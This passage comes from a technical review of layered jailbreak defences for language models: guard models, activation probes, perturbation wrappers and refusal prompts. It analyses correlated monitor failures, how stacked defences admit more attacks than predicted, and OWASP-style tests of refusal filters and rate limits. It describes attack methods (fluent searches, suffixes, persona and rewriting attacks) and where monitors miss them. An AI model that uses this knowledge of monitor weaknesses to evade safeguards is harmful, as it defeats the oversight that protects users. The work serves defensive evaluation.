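These are correlations, so Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly. The experiment added the average shift in activations from indirect to blunt wording, while leaving the text of the request unchanged. The guard had flagged 26% of the answered indirect requests. It flagged 91% with half of the average shift and 100% with the full shift. Random shifts of the same size had almost no effect. A shift calculated only from harmless requests, rewritten at the same three levels, raised the rate to 96%. Blunt phrasing alone can evidently push this guard towards a "harmful" verdict. However, Karne tested only one guard and one way of intervening, and treats the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it.

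The guard models miss some of the same requests as the target model, even though they never see its activations. Karne's explanation is that both learned to associate harm with harsh wording, which is a more specific weakness than one in the first words of an answer.

### Two monitors on one budget

If the monitors share a weakness, combining them should help less than expected from their separate figures. Karne tested all 21 pairs, blocking a request when either monitor flagged it.

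With each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But together the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When gpt-oss-safeguard alone was allowed to flag 1.8%, it missed 116, so most of the improvement came from flagging more harmless prompts.

Karne then held each pair to a combined 1%, and no pair beat the best single monitor. The best pair missed 163 (95% interval 145 to 180), roughly a tie with that monitor. All seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging the two monitors' scores, instead of letting either one block, beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133.

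Shared failures are only part of the reason. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than would be expected if their failures were independent, but often only slightly more. The largest difference was 203 misses against an expected 180, and some pairs matched the expected number almost exactly. Even if the defences in the best pair failed independently, they would be expected to miss 149 requests together, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone.

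Sharing the false positive budget causes most of the loss, because each monitor has to flag fewer requests than it would alone. WildGuard missed 177 of the 344 requests at a false positive rate of 1% and 221 at 0.5%. With seven monitors, each gets an even smaller share of the budget.

The overlap also varies widely between pairs. At the monitors' own 1% thresholds, the phi calculated from Karne's counts is about 0.51 for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard but only about 0.01 for gpt-oss-safeguard and the attention probe. The second figure may be low partly because of noise, since gpt-oss-safeguard's scores bunch so close to their maximum that between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs. The target model answers all 344 requests in some wording, so these correlations leave out the overlap between the monitors and the target model,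 where the evidence for a common weakness is strongest.

### Retraining a guard, and the cost

If a guard relies on explicit wording because of its training data, retraining it on different data should change that. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time to give a 1% false positive rate. The first results column shows recall on the 105 test requests that the target model answered in indirect wording, and the last shows average recall on 24 harmful test sets the guard had not seen.

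| Training data | Recall on answered requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with a violent or similar word flagged | Recall on other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
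| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty for changed verdicts on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training the guard on harmful requests at all three levels nearly eliminated the misses, but it then flagged one in six harmless prompts that were worded indirectly. Only the harmful training examples had used indirect wording, so the guard had replaced its old shortcut with a new one, treating indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests at all three levels to the training data removed most of these false positives.

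False alarms over individual words were harder to remove. The retrained guards flagged many more harmless prompts containing a word such as "kill" in an innocent sense than the original guard did. Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts from an over-refusal benchmark to the training data of the version trained on both kinds of request. This hardly reduced the false alarms and wiped out the gain on unseen test sets, apparently because those prompts resemble the indirect style of many attacks. The last version in the table halved the false alarms, but its rate was still 12 times that of the original guard.

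Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern, with more false positives. Its recall on answered requests rose from 5% to 90% in the final version, but that version also flagged 13% of the harmless prompts that contained harm words, up from 1.6%.

These experiments are further evidence of a shared weakness. Changing only the guard, while keeping the same requests and target model, removed most of its misses. The misses therefore cannot all come from requests that are inherently hard to recognise as harmful.

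### Correlated errors in other language models

Many guard models also share a base model or a source of training data. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) lists several guards built on Llama models, and some whose training data came from GPT-4. According to *ThinkGuard* (2025), Aegis Guard, a further-trained version of Llama Guard, behaves much like the original, though the evidence is a set of example outputs, not a count of shared errors.

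Researchers have measured shared errors more thoroughly in general-purpose language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often chose the same wrong answer, especially if they were accurate or had characteristics in common. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes grow more similar as their capabilities increase. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

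Some of these findings do not carry over to guard models. A guard has only two verdicts, so two guards that are both wrong about a request automatically agree. For a stack, it matters whether the guards are wrong about the same requests, but differences in difficulty again complicate the evidence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) analyses the results of 72 language models using statistical models that either include or ignore question difficulty. Including difficulty sharply reduced the correlations between the language models' errors and turned some from strongly positive to slightly negative.

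However, a question's difficulty may itself reflect a bias that the models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) concerns rough numerical estimates. Two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.827, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. Once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on a question within a run, its repeated answers were almost uncorrelated. Subtracting only the average across all runs left correlations of up to 0.65, because some models' runs used different versions of the prompt. The "difficult" questions here are the ones on which the models err in the same direction, so difficulty and shared bias are the same thing in this case.

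The harm from correlated errors also depends on how verdicts are combined. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. If any single defence can block a request, only one needs to detect an attack, so correlated errors do less harm than they would under a majority vote.

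### Telling a shared weakness from difficulty

Controlling for difficulty cannot settle whether defences share a weakness, because that weakness may be what makes some prompts easy to exploit. In Karne's data, the same request was hard to get answered when worded bluntly and much easier when worded indirectly. If a guard relies on the same feature of the wording as the target model, removing everything the model's behaviour can predict also removes part of their shared weakness. Alotaibi and colleagues made a similar point about the test in their first version. Their 71% is therefore best read as the part of the overlap that difficulty could explain, some of which may still come from a common flaw.

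Alotaibi and colleagues first suspected that shallow safety training causes the shared failures, and they propose testing this by changing the target model while keeping the defences fixed. If they are right, a target model with deeper safety training should lower the correlation between the defences. The new target would still have to fail often enough for the correlation to be measurable, which Llama-2-7b-chat did not.

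Karne ran about half of this experiment by repeating the guard tests with Qwen3-32B as the target model. The guards' verdicts depend only on the text, so they stayed the same, but the set of answered requests changed. With the original target, Llama Guard 3's recall was 6.4 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones. With Qwen3-32B, it was 3.4 times as high. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the ratio stayed at about 1. The overlap therefore occurs with more than one target model. But Karne did not vary the depth of safety training, and the two target models may both have learned to associate blunt wording with harm.

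To test whether the guards share a reliance on wording, a tester could run the opposite experiment, keeping the target model and requests fixed and changing one guard. They could measure phi for WildGuard paired with the original Qwen3Guard, then with the retrained version. The requests would be equally difficult for the target model both times. A lower phi with the retrained guard would suggest a shared reliance on wording, while an unchanged phi would suggest difficulty or some other common weakness. Karne's stacking tests used only the original guards.

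The two versions of the guard would need similar failure rates, because phi is unreliable when one of them hardly ever fails. Setting a separate threshold for each version could achieve this. In Karne's threshold tests, the original guard missed 55% of 88 test requests at a false positive rate of 2%, and the version trained on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels missed 48% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But with only 88 requests, each value of phi would be uncertain by roughly 0.2 either way. Halving that uncertainty would take about 350 requests.

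## When does one defence do nearly all the work?

The guard model in the seven-member stack failed so rarely that its correlations with the other members are not very informative. Its low failure rate is also why it provides almost all of the stack's protection.

Alotaibi and colleagues ran the fluent search three times in their revised study, for a total of 300 attempts against each member. The search succeeded on 74% of attempts against the undefended Vicuna-7B, with a 95% interval of 69% to 79%. The guard model cut the success rate to 3% and the perturbation aggregator cut it to 65%. The other five members left it between 72% and 75%, within the interval for the undefended model.

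Attacks succeeded 75% of the time against the refusal-priming prompt and against the early-layer probe, slightly more often than against the undefended model. This doesn't mean that these defences help attackers, because each search against a defence continued from the final prompts of the undefended search and so had more chances to succeed. The aggregator's effect is modest but probably real, since 43 attempts succeeded only without it and 15 only with it (p = 0.0003).

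The whole stack admitted 7 of 300 attempts (2.3%) and the guard model alone admitted 9, so the six other defences reduced the total by two. The result was similar in the first version of the study, where the guard model failed on one behaviour in 100 and the stack failed on none. No other member held on the behaviour where the guard failed.

### Too few failures to show a gain

If a guard model fails on only three of 100 behaviours, even a perfect stack could not show a statistically significant gain over it. The usual test for this comparison, McNemar's, uses only the behaviours on which the two systems had different results, and calculates how likely a split at least as uneven would be if each difference were a coin toss. A perfect stack would differ from the guard on three behaviours, all in the stack's favour, which gives a probability of 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. Getting below 5% would take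 at least six differences, even if all of them favoured the stack.

The three runs together produced nine failures, which is enough to detect a perfect stack but not one that is only moderately better than the guard alone. If the other six members halved the guard's true failure rate from 3% to 1.5%, a tester would need about 1,500 behaviours in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

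So the other six members may still add security, but the experiment limits their contribution against this adversary to at most about three percentage points. That could still matter to a deployer who faces many attacks, because cutting the attack success rate from 3% to 0.3% would prevent nine in ten of the remaining successes.

### The same prompts with no defence

Alotaibi and colleagues gave the same 800 prompts to every member and to the undefended Vicuna-7B, which lets us see the effect of each member on a given prompt. The last column of the table gives the correlation, over these prompts, between attack success with the member in place and attack success with no defence.

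| Member | Prompts blocked | Target model's own answer returned | Attack success | Phi with undefended control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 800 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 7 | 793 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 770 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 3 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
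| Guard model | 786 | 14 | 1.4% | 0.071 |
| No defence | 0 | 800 | 73.5% | – |

Four of the seven members returned the target model's own answer to almost every prompt. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe did so every time, so their results also have a phi of 1.000 with each other. They agree because neither changed any of the model's answers, but without the undefended control, a tester could easily conclude that the two have exactly the same weakness.

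The control explains most of the other pairs too. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one member changes what the target model generates. For these pairs, phi was always within 0.04 of the smaller of the two members' correlations with the control. The pairwise figures therefore add almost no information beyond how much each member intervened.

A low correlation with the control shows that a member changes results, but not that it improves them. The refusal-priming prompt changed 797 of the 800 answers, but attack success fell by only about two points.

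Alotaibi and colleagues also tested whether prompts found by attacking one member work against the others. Which member a prompt was used against explained 97.7% of the variation in success rates, and which search produced the prompt explained 0.7%. The search had almost nothing to adapt to in four of the members, so this result is weaker evidence than usual that attacks transfer well between defences. The test used only one set of searches, an easily attacked target model, and thresholds set to block 1% of ordinary instructions, so the same members could intervene more often under other conditions.

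### Blocking attacks that would have failed

On Llama-2-7b-chat, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts (64%), but its results were very strongly correlated with those of the undefended model (phi = 0.965). The block rate therefore probably overstates how much protection the probe added.

We can work out how little protection that leaves. If a member can only block, any prompt that succeeds against it would also have succeeded with no defence. Let p be the attack success rate with no defence and q the rate with the member. Then:

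phi = √(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)))

Since q cannot exceed p, the share of successful prompts that still succeed, q/p, must be at least phi². For the probe, phi² is 0.965², or about 0.93. The probe therefore blocked 64% of all prompts but at most 7% of those that would have worked without it.

The token-anomaly statistic blocked fewer prompts than the probe on this target model, 295 of the 800, but its phi with the control was only 0.520. Unlike the probe, it stopped prompts that would otherwise have succeeded, so a deployer who ranked the two by block rate would choose the wrong one.

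Refusal counts can mislead in the same way, because a guarded pipeline's refusals come from both the guard and the target model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Their guards replace a blocked request's answer with a fixed message, so a tester can count those messages exactly and attribute the remaining refusals to the target model.

In one comparison, the harmful requests arrived as images and the target model was InternVL3-8B, which accepts both images and text. With a guard that reads images, the pipeline refused all 100 requests, and the guard issued 99 of those refusals. With a guard that reads only text, the pipeline refused 91, none of them issued by the guard.

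The text-only guard passed every image request on unchanged, so the 91 refusals in its pipeline came from the target model alone. The pipeline with the guard that reads images had 99 refusals, so adding that guard gained about nine. Pixtral-12B answers many of these requests, and around it the same guard cut attack success from 60% to 2%, while two text-only guards left it at 59% and 61%. A guard can therefore make nearly all the refusals in both pipelines and still prevent far more successful attacks in one than in the other.

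The test can also make one guard appear responsible for nearly all of a pipeline's refusals. When attackers encoded their harmful requests, a text guard that read the encoded versions blocked 28 to 30 of 100, which was 41% to 45% of the pipeline's refusals. Some evaluations instead let the guard read the unencoded request, which a deployed guard would never see. Tested that way, the guard blocked 98 of 100 and accounted for 99% of the refusals.

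### Marginal contribution

These cases differ in what each defence is compared with. A member's *stand-alone* effect is the change in attack success when it is the only defence around the target model. Its *marginal contribution* is the change when a tester removes it from the full stack:

stand-alone effect = attack success with no defence − attack success with the member alone

marginal contribution = attack success of the stack without the member − attack success of the full stack

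A deployer deciding whether to keep a defence needs to know how much it adds to the others, but published robustness figures usually measure each defence alone. On the 800 shared prompts, the perturbation aggregator alone lowers the attack success rate by 16.5 percentage points. With the guard model already in place, only 11 of the 800 prompts still succeed, so adding the aggregator could lower the rate by at most 1.4 points.

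Under the fluent search, the guard model's stand-alone effect is about 71 points and its marginal contribution is about 55, since the stack without it admits 57% of attempts. The marginal contribution is smaller because the other six members together stop some of the attacks when the guard is gone.

A defence can provide protection even when its marginal contribution is zero. Suppose a stack contains two identical copies of the guard model. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each has a marginal contribution of zero, but removing both would take away nearly all of the protection. Adding up the marginal contributions of several defences therefore does not give the effect of removing them together.

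On a fixed list of prompts, a defence that can only veto never contributes more to a stack than it does alone, because it stops the same attacks in both cases and other defences may already stop some of them. Against an adaptive adversary, it can contribute more. In the earlier invented example, a filter and a probe each failed on every behaviour when attacked alone, so each has a stand-alone effect of zero. If no wording gets past both, removing either one would raise the stack's attack success from 0% to 100%.

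The comparison also depends on how the thresholds are set. In the first version of their study, Alotaibi and colleagues set them using the benchmark's own 100 harmless requests, and the fluent attack succeeded 35% of the time against the token-anomaly statistic. When they reset the thresholds using 805 instructions from elsewhere, attack success rose to 64%, while the false-refusal rate on the benchmark's harmless requests fell only from 9% to 8%. The statistic is therefore almost inactive in the revised study partly because of where its threshold was set. However, the original, stricter threshold would have blocked more than 1% of the 805 outside instructions.

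Removing a member can also reduce false refusals, so the deployer could set stricter thresholds for the remaining members without exceeding the refusal budget. A fair estimate of a member's marginal contribution would compare the stacks with and without it at the same false-refusal rate. Alotaibi and colleagues did not make that comparison. They also removed only the guard model from the full stack, so the other six members' individual contributions are unknown.

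### When the adversary changes

All of this concerns one adversary, and a member that is redundant against one may matter against another. The five members that can block have very different block rates depending on the type of prompt:

| Member | Vicuna-7B: fluent | Vicuna-7B: fixed suffix | Vicuna-7B: plain | Llama-2: fluent | Llama-2: fixed suffix | Llama-2: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
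| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 96% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Middle-layer probe | 0% | 22% | 89% | 49% | 93% | 94% |
| Early-layer probe | 0% | 0% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 44% |

(These are the prompts produced by a search against each member or by the two fixed attacks, which is why the token-anomaly statistic can show 0% here and still block some of the shared prompts.)

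The fixed-suffix attack succeeds on 32% of behaviours against the undefended Vicuna-7B, but on none when either the likelihood filter or the guard model is in place. The filter therefore adds nothing to this stack's security against suffix or fluent prompts as long as the guard works. It is still useful as a backup, and it can reject suffix prompts before they reach the guard, which takes more compute to run.

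A stronger suffix attack changes the ranking of the other defences. In the first version of their paper, Alotaibi and colleagues ran an adversary that optimised a new suffix for each behaviour and each defence. It succeeded on 2% of behaviours against the perturbation aggregator and 42% against the token-anomaly statistic. The fluent search in the same version reversed that order, succeeding on 54% and 35% respectively. Only the guard model did about equally well against both attacks.

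The guard's consistency did not extend to the adversary that uses another language model to rewrite requests. This adversary had a much smaller budget than the fluent search and, as expected, did worse against most members, but it did better against the guard. Alotaibi and colleagues plausibly suggest that the guard detects the fluent search's prompts as attempts to get round safety rules but misses the rewritten requests because they look harmless.

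The table shows each adversary's attack success on Vicuna-7B. The last column treats an attempt as successful if either adversary succeeded on that behaviour in that run, and can be calculated from the published counts.

| Member | Fluent search | Rewriting adversary | Either of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 76% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 78% |
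| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 77% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 76% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 75% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 69% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 21% |

The guard model no longer dominates against the rewriting adversary alone. Alotaibi and colleagues point out that about 81% of attempts fail with the guard in place, but 78% fail without it. The refusal-priming prompt, which achieved nothing against the fluent search, is clearly the strongest defence here. A deployer who had tested only with the fluent search might have removed that prompt to reduce false refusals.

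But an attacker need not stick to one method. Against an adversary free to use both, the guard model still cuts attack success from 76% to 21%, while the refusal-priming prompt makes no difference, so the guard is still the defence to keep. However, the estimated share of attempts that get past the guard, and that other defences could stop, is now about 21% rather than 3%. At that rate, a test on 100 behaviours could detect a useful second layer. The published results for the rewriting adversary cover the defences only one at a time, though, so they don't show whether the full stack would do better against it than the guard alone.

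The target model also affects which attacks are worth defending against. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks on six target models. Three attacks that rely on invented personas succeeded on 95% to 100% of behaviours with Vicuna but on none with GPT-4o. Plain harmful requests succeeded on 7% with GPT-4o. If a tester used only those three persona attacks to test defences on GPT-4o, every defence would get a perfect score without contributing anything. Luo and Han found no defence that was best in all circumstances, and they cite earlier comparisons with the same result.

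### Different defences for different threats

A defence may also seem redundant because a jailbreak benchmark doesn't include the threat that defence is meant to stop. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tried to match types of defence to types of threat, using five categories from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a community-maintained list of security risks.

The targets were four small test servers that imitate an LLM application but contain no language model. One had no defences. One had only a refusal filter, which looks for eight patterns of wording. Another had only budget controls, which cap the length of answers, restrict the choice of model and limit each user to five requests a second. The fourth combined these defences and added a login for the list of tools and a scrubber for credentials and personal data. Maiorano sent 17 attack templates to each server,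 in several forms, and counted how often a vulnerability showed up:

| Threat | No defence | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unauthorised access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leaks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The results were identical in all ten repetitions. Maiorano concludes that the refusal filter blocks jailbreaks and system prompt leaks, budget controls block data disclosure and resource use, and only the full stack blocks access to tools. A jailbreak test would make the login look useless because it doesn't stop any jailbreaks, but neither of the other two types of defence protects the tools.

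The budget controls' apparent success is less convincing. They stopped every jailbreak and every system prompt leak without examining the wording of any request. Maiorano attributes this to the rate limit. The test sent its requests in quick succession from one address, so the server accepted the first few and rejected the rest, whatever they contained. The same happened with data disclosure. Only the result for resource use shows the controls working as designed.

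A second experiment used 60 attack templates and five paraphrases of each, generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. When requests were sent at full speed, the two servers with a rate limit blocked at least 98% of them. When Maiorano slowed the requests enough to avoid the limit, the server with only budget controls blocked none. The refusal filter blocked 4 of 20 original jailbreaks (20%) and 5 of 100 paraphrases (5%). It also blocked 2 of 8 original system prompt leak attacks and none of their 40 paraphrases. The samples are small, but the filter missed most of the original attacks in both categories, even though it had stopped every jailbreak in the first experiment.

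The block rate of the budget controls started at zero, so it could not fall under paraphrasing. Maiorano describes these controls as resistant to paraphrasing because the rate did not fall. A limit on answer length or request rate should work regardless of wording, but this experiment does not test that.

The full stack blocked exactly as many of these requests as the refusal filter alone, because the login and the scrubber apply to other parts of the application. The count stayed the same when a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was put behind the full stack. Maiorano cautiously interprets this to mean that the model's safety training contributed nothing measurable. Even that may be too strong, because the test recognised refusals only by the filter's stock phrase or an error code and would have missed any that Gemini worded differently. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a separate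 judge to identify the target model's own refusals.

The servers also mostly repeat what they receive, so the counts measure which requests a control intercepts, not how often a real application would do harm. Maiorano also did not test the full stack with one type of defence removed. The study therefore measures the effect of the refusal filter alone and of the budget controls alone, and Maiorano acknowledges that its design cannot show whether defences strengthen or weaken each other.

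## Why can a stack admit more than its members' figures predict?

The intersection estimate is the share of behaviours on which every member failed when attacked separately, so it already allows for members that fail on the same behaviours. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) checked it in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the revised version of the seven-member study, by attacking the assembled stacks with the same fluent search. Wherever there were enough successful attacks to compare, the stack still admitted more than the estimate.

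### Attacks on the assembled stacks

Each figure in the table is a share of 300 attempts, from three runs on 100 behaviours.

| Target model | Stack | Attack on the stack | Intersection estimate | Strongest member alone | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | All seven members | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | Six members, no guard model | 57.3% | 47.3% | 64.7% | 0.0018 |
| Vicuna-7B | Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72.3% | 65.3% | 72.0% | 0.0086 |
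| Vicuna-7B | Middle-layer and early-layer probes | 74.7% | 67.3% | 72.7% | 0.0007 |
| Vicuna-7B | Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 75.7% | 67.0% | 73.0% | 0.0005 |
| Vicuna-7B | Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 65.7% | 59.0% | 64.7% | 0.0375 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Six members, no guard model | 6.3% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 0.0007 |

With the guard model in place, too few attacks succeed for a useful comparison. The full stack admitted 7 attempts on Vicuna-7B, where the estimate was 5, and none on Llama-2-7b-chat, where the estimate was 1.

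Without the guard model, the stack on Vicuna-7B admitted 10 points more than estimated. Multiplying the six members' failure rates would have given 14%, so allowing for shared failures removes most, but not all, of the error. The stack was still about 7 points better than its strongest member, the perturbation aggregator, but that was less than half the 17-point gain the estimate had implied.

The four pairs admitted 6.7 to 8.7 points more than estimated, and none did better than its stronger member alone. Adding the weaker defence in any of these pairs would increase computation and false refusals without measurably improving security. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the six-member stack admitted nearly five times its estimate, and slightly more than the refusal-priming prompt did alone.

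The p-values come from McNemar's test, which here compares two results for each attempt: whether the attack on the stack succeeded, and whether the separate attacks on its members all succeeded on the same behaviour in the same run.

For the six-member stack on Llama-2-7b-chat, the two results differ on 19 attempts. On 17 of these, the attack on the stack succeeded although at least one separate attack had failed. On the other 2, the attack on the stack failed although every separate attack had succeeded. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the split would be like the result of 19 coin tosses, which can produce no heads in 1 way, one head in 19 and two heads in 171. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 19 + 171)/2¹⁹, or about 0.0007.

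Alotaibi and Ahmed pooled the three runs because picking the smallest of three separate p-values would have roughly tripled the risk of a false positive. The true p-values are probably somewhat higher than the pooled ones, because three attempts on each of 100 behaviours are not 300 independent attempts. But for the five stacks without the guard model on Vicuna-7B, all 15 gaps in the individual runs were positive, from 4 to 15 points. The intersection estimate is clearly too low in these experiments, although the test does not identify the cause.

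### Do the members interfere with each other?

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between members, which tests of individual members cannot detect. The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change what the target model receives, so a later part of the pipeline may get an input it never got when tested alone.

Defences can interfere with each other. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tests four defences for AI agents with a long-term memory, where an attacker may plant false entries. When the researchers wrapped all four around the memory store, one of them, which re-ranks the retrieved entries, lost access to the store and failed on every question. The bug caused a crash, and they fixed it before the reported runs, but they warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

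The evidence that interference caused the gaps in the seven-member study is much weaker. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the probes read activations that other members have already altered, but they describe the probes as scoring the original prompt under the target model's default system prompt. So only the refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator can affect each other in the six-member stack.

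The clearest interaction in the study is that the stack refused some harmless requests that no member had refused alone. An effect like this makes a stack stricter, so it should lower attack success. Something else must raise attack success for the stack to admit more attacks than its members' figures predict.

The pairs provide a better test. The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic both inspect the original prompt and can only veto it, so neither can change what the other receives. Together they still admitted 7.0 points more than estimated. The two probes cannot affect each other either, and their gap was 7.3 points. The other two pairs, which each include a member that changes the target model's input, had gaps of 8.7 and 6.7 points. Since a gap of about 7 points can arise without any interaction, there is little left for interaction to explain in those pairs.

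### A wrapper that may help the attacker

The perturbation aggregator is the most plausible source of harm in the stack. It follows the majority of the model's answers to altered copies of a prompt, so it protects the model only if the model refuses most of those copies. If small changes in wording disrupt the model's refusals more than they disrupt the attack, the model may comply with most copies. The aggregator would then return a harmful answer to a prompt that the model alone would have refused.

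On Vicuna-7B, the wrapper reduced attack success from 74% to 60%, even on prompts optimised against it.

On Llama-2-7b-chat, the search succeeded on 50% of behaviours against the wrapper and 15% against the undefended model. Most of that difference comes from the prompts. A search against the wrapper looks for wordings that work across several altered copies, and these wordings also work better on the undefended model. They succeeded 42% of the time there and 53% of the time with the wrapper in place.

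The remaining 11 points are weak evidence of harm. The attack succeeded only with the wrapper on 23 behaviours and only without it on 12. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. The comparison also covers only one run, and it is biased towards finding more successes with the wrapper because the search selected these prompts for their success against it. On prompts optimised against the undefended model, the split was 11 to 9.

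Alotaibi and Ahmed also report that Llama-2-7b-chat refused 70 of 100 prompts when undefended and only 4 behind the wrapper. That fits the proposed mechanism, but the two sets of prompts came from different searches. The wrapper still stopped every attack that used the fixed suffix, the type of attack it was built for.

### Random misses in the separate searches

A simpler explanation for the gap is that the search sometimes fails to find an attack that exists. The intersection estimate includes a behaviour only if a separate search succeeds against every member, so one unlucky search excludes it, but only one search has to succeed against the stack itself.

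The undefended model gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not make the following calculation, but their published figures are sufficient for it. One search against the undefended Vicuna-7B succeeds on 74% of behaviours, and the results of two searches correlate at 0.620. The formula for joint failures then gives the share of behaviours on which both succeed:

0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.667

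Suppose a deployer mistook these two runs for tests of two different defences. The intersection estimate would be 66.7%, but an attack on this imaginary stack would succeed 74% of the time. Even with no defences, the gap is 7.3 points, which is within the range of 6.7 to 8.7 points for the real pairs.

McNemar's test would not reveal the mistake. Applying it here requires knowing the share of behaviours on which three undefended runs would all succeed, which depends on how difficulty varies between behaviours. If the chance of success follows a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with the same average and correlation, that share is about 63%. In 300 attempts, the third run would then succeed on about 34 where at least one of the first two had failed, and fail on about 12 where both had succeeded. That split gives a p-value of about 0.002, well within the range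 for the real pairs.

Six searches give more chances for a miss. Under the same assumption, six runs against the undefended model would all succeed on about 56% of behaviours, 18 points below the rate for a single run. The gap for the six-member stack was 10 points, so misses could account for all of it.

The attack is much less consistent on Llama-2-7b-chat, where a single undefended run succeeds on 14.7% of behaviours. Six runs would all succeed on about 1% of behaviours, or from 0.2% to 3.4% depending on which of the three control correlations is used. The actual estimate for the six members was 1.3%.

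This evidence does not prove that misses caused the gaps. The real members have different failure rates, and each search against a defence starts from the prompts of an undefended search, which could make their results more alike. But the correlations between the real pairs already include any such effect, and most were no higher than the correlation between undefended runs. The results on shared prompts also support misses as the explanation, because the likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic left almost all of the target model's answers unchanged.

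Alotaibi and Ahmed used repeated undefended runs as a control when interpreting the correlations between members, but not when interpreting the gap between a stack and its estimate. They published the results for each behaviour, so anyone could compare the intersection of two undefended runs with the third run to see how large the gap is without defences.

### An error that can go either way

Random misses make the intersection estimate too low, but an attack on the stack needs one prompt that gets past every member, and this joint constraint can make the estimate too high.

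The two counts in McNemar's test show how these effects combine:

stack's attack success − intersection estimate = share of attempts where only the attack on the stack succeeded − share where only the separate attacks all succeeded

Misses in the separate searches increase the first share. Joint constraints and misses in the search against the stack increase the second. An interaction between members could increase the first share if it weakens the stack, or the second if it strengthens the stack. Because the gap is the difference between the two shares, a small gap may result from two large errors that nearly cancel.

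The six-member stack on Vicuna-7B may be an example. Its attack success was about 7 points below that of its strongest member, the aggregator, which suggests that the members together did constrain the search. The evidence is limited because the 95% intervals overlap (51% to 62% for the stack and 59% to 70% for the aggregator). If the stack had only matched the aggregator, the gap would have been 17 points, close to the 18 that misses alone would produce over six undefended runs.

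Alotaibi and Ahmed call the intersection estimate a best case. That fits their revised results, but a deployer cannot rely on the estimate as an upper or lower bound, because the balance between misses and joint constraints depends on the search and the stack.

The same uncertainty affects the choice of defences. Luo and Han first ruled out defences and combinations that degraded the target model's answers too much. They then picked the best options at each stage of the pipeline and tested combinations of them across stages. This keeps the number of tests manageable, and the final figures come from assembled pipelines. But a defence that achieves little alone but a lot in combination could drop out before anyone tests the combination.

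### Defences trained into the same model

The defences discussed so far leave the target model's weights unchanged. Developers also build defences into the weights through further training, and a later round of training can damage a defence built by an earlier one. The earlier defence's robustness figure is then wrong even for a fixed list of prompts, because it was measured before the later training changed the model.

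Researchers first studied such conflicts in image classifiers. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) paired each of three methods for proving ownership of a model or its training data with each of two kinds of protective training. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can influence the model, and adversarial training teaches the model to classify slightly altered images correctly.

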